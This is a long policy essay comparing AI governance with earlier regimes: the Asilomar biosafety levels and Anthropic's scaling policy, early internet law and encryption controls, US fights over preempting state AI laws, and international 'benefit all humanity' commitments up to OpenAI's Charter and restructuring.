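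In October 2025 the institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. This is closer to the 2015 position on germline editing than to the 1974 letter, and it has the same weakness, because nobody has said how to tell when the conditions are met. But it addresses Jasanoff's complaint, since scientists could not lift the ban by themselves.

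### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

The containment levels have had a wider influence than the moratorium. The four biosafety levels that laboratories now use for dangerous germs closely resemble P1 to P4. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

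Each level required stronger security and tighter limits on use. Anthropic promised that if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, the company would pause until the safeguards were adequate. This corresponds to Asilomar's list of deferred experiments, which scientists were not to attempt with the containment then available. Anthropic first applied Level 3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out, so it started with the stricter standard, much as the Asilomar statement had recommended.

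AI companies borrowed the idea of matching precautions to danger, but their situation differs from a laboratory's. A biologist usually knows which germ they are handling and can look up its biosafety level before starting, whereas an AI developer has to train a model before testing what it can do. Laboratories also keep their organisms inside, while AI companies earn money by letting people use their models. Safeguards therefore have to work while millions of people are using the model, and there is no real equivalent of the airtight cabinet. Nor has anyone found a good counterpart to Brenner's weakened bacteria, which would be a model that works where its developer runs it but not if someone steals it.

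Anthropic also wrote its own levels, decided which one applied to its models, and could change them. It changed them in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

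NIH had also relaxed its rules, but for a different reason. In 1978, after consulting the public, it lowered the containment levels because experts had concluded that the usual bacterium was harmless. Anthropic weakened its commitment because of what its rivals might do, while its models were becoming more capable. Its position is not unreasonable, since a pause by one careful developer might only put a less careful one in the lead. NIH's grantees had much less reason to worry about this, because a university team waiting for a P4 laboratory knew that every other team with federal money had to wait for one too.

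## What did the internet's early rules teach, and why do people draw opposite lessons from them?

The National Institutes of Health could set rules for university biologists because it paid for their work. The American government had paid for the early internet too: Defense Department contracts covered the first research, and the National Science Foundation managed the main network through the 1980s, as Vermeer describes. In 1995 the foundation stopped funding that network and left it to private companies, just as large numbers of ordinary people were starting to go online. Officials could no longer set rules as a condition of funding, so anyone who wanted rules for the internet had to get them from legislatures and courts, though many early users thought governments shouldn't try to regulate it.

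### Declaring cyberspace independent

John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, stated the boldest version of this view. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the governments of the industrial world that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". He argued that they had no moral right to rule internet users, who had never consented to it. He also gave practical reasons: cyberspace lay outside national borders, its inhabitants had no bodies to coerce, and property law applied to matter, which cyberspace lacked.

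These practical reasons are checkable, like Einstein's about the atom, and most of them were wrong. Users still had bodies, and the companies that served them had offices, bank accounts and computers in particular countries. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, after experts advised that it could locate about 70 percent of those users. Yahoo soon banned such items from its auctions. Barlow also called cyberspace "an act of nature", but it began with military research contracts.

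Barlow's immediate target was the Communications Decency Act, part of a telecommunications law that President Clinton signed on the day of the declaration. The act made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online. It also contained Section 230, which Barlow doesn't mention. That section gave online companies much of the independence he wanted for their users.

In 1991 a federal court compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop, which isn't liable for a defamatory book unless it knows or should know what is in it. Four years later a New York court compared a rival service, Prodigy, to a newspaper, because it screened what its users posted, and held that it could be liable as a publisher. A company that tried to remove abuse therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored it. Two congressmen, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that added risk. Under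 it, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and the service may remove offensive material in good faith without becoming liable. In 1997 a federal appeals court interpreted the protection broadly enough to cover a company that had been slow to act after a victim complained.

That June the Supreme Court struck down the act's ban on indecency but left Section 230 in place. Five days later the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary law simple and predictable. The Framework argued that technology was changing so fast that rules about a particular technology would probably be out of date before they took effect. It also warned against assuming that the rules for telephones and broadcasting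 would fit the internet. According to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), Clinton told federal agencies to follow the same principles in any future action on electronic commerce.

The Framework called on governments to enforce contracts, protect copyright and prevent fraud, although people sometimes remember it as a call for lawlessness. It also acknowledged that self-regulation might not be enough to keep electronic payments safe.

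### The law of the horse

Lawyers were meanwhile arguing over whether the internet needed its own law. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a 1996 conference on cyberspace law that the subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Courts had decided many cases about the sale of horses, their kicks and their veterinary care, but a course collecting these cases would teach students little, because the principles came from contract and negligence law. Easterbrook advised lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computer networks. He also doubted that anyone understood the new technology well enough to write special rules for it.

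Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in 1999 that cyberspace did have something general to teach. He described four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices, and "architecture", meaning the way people have built the world. A child trying to buy pornography in a shop has trouble hiding his age, but on the internet of the 1990s he was anonymous by default. Software had changed what a seller could know, so the same law could have quite different effects in the two places, and people could change those effects by rewriting the software.

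Lessig's argument also counters Barlow's view that cyberspace was free by nature. If that freedom depended on design, a company or a government could remove it by changing the design. Engineers were already making decisions that a legislature would have made elsewhere. Vermeer notes that the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, refused an American request to make wiretapping easier. He also suggests that an early change to the system that matches website names to addresses might have made censorship harder.

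Easterbrook's approach worked well for much of what people did online, since fraud by email is still fraud. It worked badly for Prodigy, because the old rules treated a company as either a bookshop or a newspaper, and so punished Prodigy for trying to behave well. Easterbrook and his critics could both be right, since they needed only some cases like Prodigy's and he needed only to show that such cases were uncommon. Their dispute suggests a practical test. Before deciding that a new era has begun, an institution can apply the existing rule to a real case and see whether the result defeats the rule's purpose.

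### Is a computer like a piece of land?

People called the internet "cyberspace" and spoke of "visiting" a "site" at an "address". Some companies asked courts to take this language literally. The law protects land so strongly that an owner can sue a trespasser who did no damage. For movable property, such as a car, the owner normally has to show that someone took it, damaged it or interfered with its use.

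In 2000 the auction company eBay used this second kind of claim against Bidder's Edge, a site that compared prices across auctions. Bidder's Edge sent eBay's computers up to 100,000 requests a day, at most about 1.5 percent of eBay's traffic. The judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop anyway, reasoning that if he allowed one company to do this, others would follow and together they could overload the system.

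In *Intel v. Hamidi*, Intel sued Ken Hamidi, a dismissed employee, for trespass to its computers. He had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. He did not breach any security, and he stopped writing to anyone who asked. Intel won in two courts, although the emails had not slowed or damaged its computers. Supporters of Intel argued that courts should treat a computer server like land, so that the owner could exclude people without proving harm.

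In 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected this by four votes to three. The majority observed that people also call the internet a "net" and a "web", neither of which suggests land, and remarked that "metaphor is a two-edged sword". Its better reason was based on how the internet works. A server connected to the internet exists partly to receive messages from strangers, and every email passes through other people's machines. A right to exclude any unwanted signal could therefore make ordinary communication unlawful. An owner can fence a field without making it useless, so this is the kind of critical difference Bartha asks for.

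The same comparison lasted longer in the armed forces. Maas's survey, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, connects the American description of cyberspace as a military "domain", like land, sea, air and space, with the military's larger role in computer security and the creation of US Cyber Command. Strategists then borrowed deterrence from the nuclear field, hoping that threats of retaliation would stop foreign hackers. But a victim may need months to find out who broke in, and most intrusions are too small to justify a serious response. A government also can't demonstrate a cyber weapon without helping its enemy block it. In 2018 Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", which means confronting hackers continually instead of waiting to punish them. Deterrence may still help explain why no state has attempted a cyberattack that would kill thousands of Americans, but it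 did not stop the spying and theft.

### The attempt to restrict encryption

The Clinton administration told other governments to leave electronic commerce alone even as it tried to control encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

In the 1970s, academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried unsuccessfully to stop the funding. It then warned the organisers of a cryptography symposium that the event would violate rules on arms exports. Congress held hearings, and in 1979 the agency began talking to academics instead. According to Vermeer, these talks led to an agreement on limited security review that worked for a time.

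The government classed encryption as a munition and generally refused export licences for mass-market products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

- 40 bits: 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits: 2^56, which is 65,536 times as many

In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit encryption key in three and a half hours, using about 250 idle computers. The next year Barlow's Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

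At home the government tried a different method. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with much stronger 80-bit keys. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies each held half of a copy, an arrangement called "key escrow". During a call, the chip also transmitted the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the conversation's key and listen.

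Clipper was voluntary, and few people wanted it. Criminals could buy other encryption, and foreign customers had no reason to choose a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the block of data that gave the government access. The receiving chip checked the block with only 16 bits, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed, often in less than an hour. The user could then use the chip's strong encryption without letting the government decrypt the messages.

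The export rules lasted longer but failed for related reasons. Encryption is mathematics and software, which people can easily copy. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 1996 without charging him. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies complained of losing sales to foreign competitors that faced no such limits. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the rules violated the right to free speech because they restricted the publication of source code. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most encryption products after a technical review.

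Vermeer puts much of the blame on officials who stopped seeking agreement with universities and business. Better consultation would have reduced the bitterness, but it could not have stopped programmers in other countries from writing the same software. Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though determined people could still get it. The NSA may have considered the delay worthwhile, but outsiders can't judge what it gained because the results are secret. The harm is easier to see. Companies built weak "export-grade" options into their products, and researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2015 and 2023.

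### Two lessons for AI

Supporters of light regulation for AI point to the commercial side of this history. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promised a bill modelled on the approach Clinton and Congress took to the early internet. In September 2026 Roger Williams, a Republican congressman from Texas, said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that the private sector should first have a chance to compete and grow. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed that month also resembles the self-regulation of 1997.

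Others draw the opposite lesson from social media. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told an AI hearing in 2023 that Congress had failed on social media and must now act on AI before the risks became real. Some Republicans agree. Blackburn (2026), in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, argues that if Congress had passed even light rules for the online world, such as a national privacy standard, it would now have a foundation for dealing with AI.

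Encryption is an awkward case for both sides. The government restricted it early, well before most homes had an internet connection, and still failed. But the failure doesn't show that restraint would be right for every technology, because encryption protects its users and the restrictions left them less secure.

### Did restraint produce the growth?

Anupam Chander, a law professor, argued in 2014 that American companies came to dominate the web in considerable part because the law of the 1990s shielded them from liability for their users' posts and copyright infringements, and imposed few duties to protect privacy. European and Asian companies, he argued, faced stricter rules. His argument is plausible for a business like YouTube, which could hardly have watched every video before publishing it.

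The economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker compared thousands of online advertising campaigns before and after Europe restricted the tracking of users. They found that display advertisements in the affected countries became about 65 percent less effective at changing what people said they intended to buy. This was a serious cost, because advertising paid for most free websites. However, the study measured the effect of one kind of privacy rule, and we can infer very little from it about what it would cost an AI company to test a model for dangerous abilities.

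Other explanations for American success are at least as strong. Yahoo, Amazon and eBay all started before Section 230 became law. American founders had venture capital, leading universities and a huge market that shared one language. The European Union gave websites a similar, though more conditional, protection from liability in 2000, but no European company comparable to Google followed. The Chinese government censored Alibaba and Tencent heavily but also protected them from foreign competitors, and both became enormous.

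Regulation even helped the internet grow. The Federal Communications Commission had long required the big telephone companies to open their lines to data services on fair terms, and it exempted those services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. Without these rules, getting online by telephone would have cost much more. A later White House report called the principles of 1997 "durable", but it came from the same administration that had issued them.

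The evidence therefore supports the narrower lesson that protection from liability helped companies whose business was publishing other people's words. It isn't clear that AI companies are in that position. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* says that Section 230 might protect a chatbot's developer if a court treats the chatbot like a search engine, but that the developer could be liable for false or unlawful statements if the court decides the chatbot creates its own content. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned toward the second view at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court decided the case without settling the question.

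### Did legislators wait too long on social media?

This argument requires two things to be true: that social media did serious harm, and that earlier laws would have prevented it.

The evidence of harm is real but mixed. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health, particularly depression. But in 2023 a National Academies committee reviewed the wider research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population. Both findings can be right, because a product can hurt some people badly while hardly changing the average. Early Facebook was also very different from a modern video feed.

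It is harder to show what an earlier law would have done. Congress did legislate early to protect children. Its 1996 law targeted online pornography, but the courts struck down the main provision. In 1998 it required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Many companies responded by banning children that young, who got around the bans by lying about their age. Neither law dealt with endless feeds or algorithms that recommend extreme material, because nobody had built them yet.

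Repealing Section 230 might not have done much. Much of the content people blame for harm is lawful speech, which the US Constitution protects whether or not a website has immunity. A repeal could have mattered more for features that companies designed themselves and for cases where they ignored clear warnings about a particular user.

Congress is easier to blame for its inaction in the 2010s than in the 1990s. By the 2010s the companies were rich and their methods well known, but Congress still passed no general privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2, but it stalled largely because Californians objected that it would override their own stronger law. Restraint in the 1990s can't explain that failure, since members of both parties wanted to act but could not agree on whether a federal law should replace state laws.

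### The fight over state AI laws

The same disagreement is now delaying AI legislation. The computer industry's trade group, CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a state law that conflicts with it, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Republicans and the Trump administration have tried several ways to restrain state AI regulation, some with Democratic help.

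| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Provision in a budget bill, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 | A ten-year moratorium |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Justice Department lawsuits, and loss of some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" laws |
| June 2026 | Draft House bill | A three-year override |
| July 2026 | Proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission | State laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
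| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on developers over risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports |
| November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Weaker state laws give way, and stronger ones survive |

The executive branch has had some effect without a statute. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that a Republican AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary with nearly 70 percent of the vote. In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued, but before any court had ruled. Connecticut's governor signed a broad law that month despite industry requests for a veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group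 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers each of these moves and reports the view of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center. He contends that neither the president nor the trade commission has the power to erase state laws.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill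 to preserve stronger state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes.

Neither lesson from the internet settles who should make the rules. Someone who believes in restraint can want a federal law that stops the states from acting, and someone who thinks Congress waited too long can also want a single federal law, provided it is strong. Blackburn wants both new safeguards and "one rulebook", though in 2025 she led the effort to remove the ten-year moratorium.

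Early internet law offers precedents for both sides of this argument too. The 1997 Framework warned that inconsistent state and local taxes would stifle online commerce. The next year Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. A three-year override for AI could also become permanent. In 2003 a weak federal law on junk email replaced a California law that would have required senders to get permission first.

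States have also produced rules that worked. California's requirement that companies tell people when hackers steal their data took effect in 2003, and every other state had copied the idea by 2018. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that such laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent. The benefit was modest, but it came from the kind of patchwork of state laws that the industry warns about.

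The industry's complaint about conflicting state laws has some merit. At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers of CCIA pointed out that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed for verification. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that small companies would struggle most with conflicting rules. CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much less persuasive, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption.

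Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so a freeze could leave states unable to respond to new dangers. In 1997 the Framework treated rapid change as a reason not to write rules, because they would soon be out of date, whereas Fiefia treats it as a reason to let states keep writing them. Both arguments have some merit, and they are compatible if legislators write rules that they can revise quickly, which Congress seldom does.

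None of the three panellists was confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had not agreed whether federal rules should override state rules.

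## What have promises to benefit all humanity delivered?

People who announce a new era usually make promises to the whole world. Since 1945, diplomats and scientists have promised to use nuclear energy, outer space, the deep seabed, communications satellites and the human genome for the good of all humanity. AI companies now make the same promise in almost the same words.

A promise to benefit all humanity can mean at least three things: sharing gains such as money, equipment or knowledge, sharing control with the people affected, or avoiding harm to others. An institution can keep one of these promises without keeping the others. A company can sell a useful product cheaply in every country and still make all the important decisions itself, and an authority in which every state has a vote may have nothing to share.

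### Nuclear assistance

Article II of the IAEA Statute commits the agency to sharing the gains of atomic energy, by enlarging its contribution to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world", and to avoiding harm, by keeping the agency's help out of military use. Most control over the agency lies with a board of 35 states, which reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

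The agency shares gains through technical cooperation, providing equipment, training and fellowships. Health is the main focus, followed by food and farming. In the 1990s, for example, the agency helped release millions of sterilised male tsetse flies on the main island of Zanzibar, which wiped out the local flies and the cattle disease they carried.

IAEA members pay for the agency's technical cooperation through a voluntary fund. In 2024 the target was €96 million, and according to the IAEA, 111 states paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The fund still reached 95 percent of its target, so most of the states that paid nothing must have had very small shares. In 1996 the United States provided about a third of the $49 million that members paid, and GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, reported that a few donors, including the United States and Japan,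 were paying for most of the programme.

The programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed, according to the IAEA. It is much harder to say what this achieved. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997) found that most of the evaluations and project files its auditors reviewed did not assess the programme's impact, and that nobody had set criteria for success. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) still found the programme's measures outdated. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in June that the work was vital for the least developed countries, but this was a diplomatic endorsement rather than an evaluation.

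The auditors also objected to how widely the agency spread its help. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism, received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007. India, Israel and Pakistan received help although they had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the summary in Iran Watch's *Report on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). The vast majority of projects involved no sensitive material or technology, but the two duties in Article II still conflict. If the agency refused every state that a large donor distrusted, it might prevent some harm, but it would no longer serve the whole world.

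The agency can inspect the projects it assists and withdraw its help from a government that misuses it, but a poor country that wants more help cannot require anyone to fund it.

### The complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states that renounced nuclear weapons help in return with peaceful nuclear energy from members able to provide it (Article IV), and good-faith negotiations towards disarmament (Article VI).

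Many of the states without nuclear weapons say they kept their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the five recognised nuclear states did not. All five are modernising their nuclear weapons. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group restrict sales of the most sensitive equipment even to countries that accept full inspections, yet in 2008 they made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to withhold renewal. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

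The nuclear states reply that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. They add that Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and that they can't safely give up their weapons while their rivals keep theirs. They also argue that the right to peaceful nuclear energy depends on the promise not to build weapons, so export controls protect the treaty's bargain.

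The reply about exports is fairly strong, given what India did with a reactor supplied for peaceful research, but the one about disarmament is weaker. The United States and Russia made most of the cuts, largely because the Cold War ended, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. China is building more warheads. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament negotiations, not merely hold them. But when the Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan over this duty, the court dismissed the cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed them.

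The order in which each side had to act helps to explain the result. The states without nuclear weapons accepted limits when they joined the treaty, while the nuclear states promised to negotiate later. Once the treaty was permanent, the nuclear states had what they wanted from it and little reason to hurry the negotiations.

### The common heritage of mankind

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development, and forbids them to claim territory there. But its drafters created no fund or agency to carry out the first of these duties. In 1996 the UN General Assembly declared that states were free to determine all aspects of their cooperation in space, which left the duty with little force.

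Governments took the promise to avoid harm more seriously. The Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage that its space objects cause, and a later convention set out how to claim compensation. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

People everywhere have also gained from weather satellites and satellite navigation, but mainly because governments chose to give the data and signals away. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilian aircraft free use of GPS, though no treaty required him to.

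In November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that states treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. It would belong to no state, and states would manage it together for everyone, including countries too poor to exploit it. Pardo expected great wealth from the metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied this principle to the Moon. Its members promised to set up an international system for sharing lunar resources once mining became feasible. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in 2024 left 17 members. Since 2015 the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that allow companies to own what they extract in space.

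The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to apply the principle of common heritage to the seabed. A company that wanted to mine generally had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The authority would license one and reserve the other for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the company did not know which site it would get, it had no reason to offer a poor one.

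The 1982 text also obliged miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise on request. It limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and it required member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The Reagan administration refused to sign it, and most other industrial states did not ratify it.

By 1994 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was about to come into force without most industrial states, so governments negotiated a revision that met most of those states' objections. The revision dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to pay for the first mine of the Enterprise, the seabed authority's own mining company. The Enterprise would have to start through joint ventures and operate commercially. Groups of large consumers, investors and producers each gained the power to block decisions in the authority's council.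 Most industrial states then joined, although the United States still has not.

Some developing countries felt that the revision had removed the substance of the bargain. That's a reasonable complaint, but an authority without the countries able to mine would have had very little to share. No company has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so the authority has no royalties to share now. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for such mining under American law, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied within days. The United States is outside the agreement and may start taking the resource without the 170 members who share control of it.

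### INTELSAT and the human genome

INTELSAT, founded in 1964, ran the first worldwide satellite communications network. The United States was well ahead in communications satellites and wanted political credit in poorer countries during the Cold War. Congress created Comsat, a private company under federal supervision, instead of leaving the business to the telephone company AT&T, which might have dominated it. The American government invited other countries to become joint owners of the network.

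Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, a member's ownership followed its use of the network:

share of capital = share of revenue = share of total use

Intelsat's members invested in proportion to their use of the system, so a country that sent a tenth of the traffic put up about a tenth of the money. Votes on the board also followed use, but no member could hold more than 40 percent. Comsat, the American member, had begun with 61 percent of the investment, so the voting rules limited American control without giving every country an equal say.

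INTELSAT charged the same for a circuit on every route, so busy Atlantic traffic helped pay for links to small countries. The yearly charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 in the early 1980s. Better satellites explain most of that fall, but the single price extended it to places that a commercial operator might have served last. INTELSAT also helped members build ground stations while leaving satellite launches to a very small group, which mattered because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead.

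The arrangement depended on limited competition. Members had to consult INTELSAT before using a rival international system, but in the 1980s the United States began licensing competitors, and undersea cables later took much of the profitable traffic. Members privatised the network in 2001 but kept a small intergovernmental body to hold the new company to its promises to serve poorer countries.

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, shared its data with the public. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, leaders of the main laboratories agreed to put stretches of DNA sequence longer than 1,000 letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. These Bermuda Principles broke sharply with normal practice, since scientists usually keep their data private until they publish. The principles had no legal force, but the American government and the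 Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of the work and made rapid release a condition of their grants.

The company Celera sequenced some genes before the public project did, and for up to two years it restricted how others could use the data. The economist Heidi Williams later found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 percent. The openness required by the Bermuda Principles therefore benefited science in general, but a country needed laboratories to use the data, and drug companies could still charge what they liked for products based on it.

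| | Who decided | Who paid | Who gained | What anyone could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA assistance | A board that favours nuclear states | Donors, chiefly rich states | Most of the world's countries, by an uncertain amount | Peaceful use of the help |
| Outer Space Treaty | Each spacefaring state | Each spacefaring state | Users of free data and signals | Payment for damage |
| Seabed authority | Its members, with blocking blocs | Its members and licence holders | Almost nobody so far | Licence terms, against members |
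| INTELSAT | Owners, largely by use | Owners, by use | Owners and their callers | Contracts, and consultation on rivals |
| Bermuda Principles | Laboratories and their funders | Governments and a charity | Anyone able to use the data | Release of data, through grants |

INTELSAT and the genome project delivered the most, and in both cases sharing also benefited the people who paid. An American telephone company gained nothing from a satellite unless someone abroad had a ground station, and geneticists who released their data got access to everyone else's. Sharing seabed mines or nuclear equipment offered the owners much less in return. Governments kept those promises voluntary or, as with seabed mining in 1994, weakened them shortly before they became binding. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give a reason to ask what the party making a promise would gain by keeping it.

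### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. A fiduciary is legally bound to put another's interests first, but humanity has no obvious way to enforce that duty in court.

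OpenAI's Charter promises broadly distributed benefits and safety research. Its most unusual commitment, known as stop-and-assist, is that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and would help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI also said it would cooperate with other institutions, but it did not offer outsiders a vote.

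According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's early tax filings described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That changed in 2019, when it set up a for-profit company to raise money. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first investors, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the cap. A restructuring in October 2025 abolished the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and took a stake of about 26 percent. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake at about $130 billion and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI risks.

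The nonprofit gave up a claim on extreme profits in return for a share of ordinary ones. Suppose that the caps allowed investors C in total and that the company eventually paid out V. Under the old rule the nonprofit would receive V − C, or nothing if V was less than C. Under the new one it receives 0.26V, leaving aside later share issues and an extra stake due if the company reaches a certain value. The new rule gives the nonprofit more as long as

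0.26V > V − C, which means V < 1.35C

Above that point the Foundation does worse, because it keeps 26 cents of each further dollar instead of the whole dollar. It can start spending much sooner, but humanity loses most if one AI company earns an enormous share of the world's income, which is the future the cap was meant for.

To restructure, OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and put safety first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. The most important requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not investors' returns, when they make decisions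 about safety and security.

| Earlier commitment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Abolished |
| The nonprofit governs AGI once someone at OpenAI builds it | Abolished |
| Stop-and-assist | Still in the Charter, with no public plan for carrying it out |
| Independent nonprofit oversight | Two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit only on its board |

*OpenAI Report Card* notes that the second of those directors, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline. The Foundation's safety committee has some power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that the committee had formally asked to delay two models and had met no resistance. But its members are part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the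 company.

OpenAI's newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission and adds that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, which comes closer to a promise of shared control than anything in the Charter. It omits the fiduciary duty to humanity and the stop-and-assist commitment, though Altman expects periods when OpenAI will work with other AGI projects on safety before going further. Under the "adaptability" principle, OpenAI reserves the right to change the other principles.

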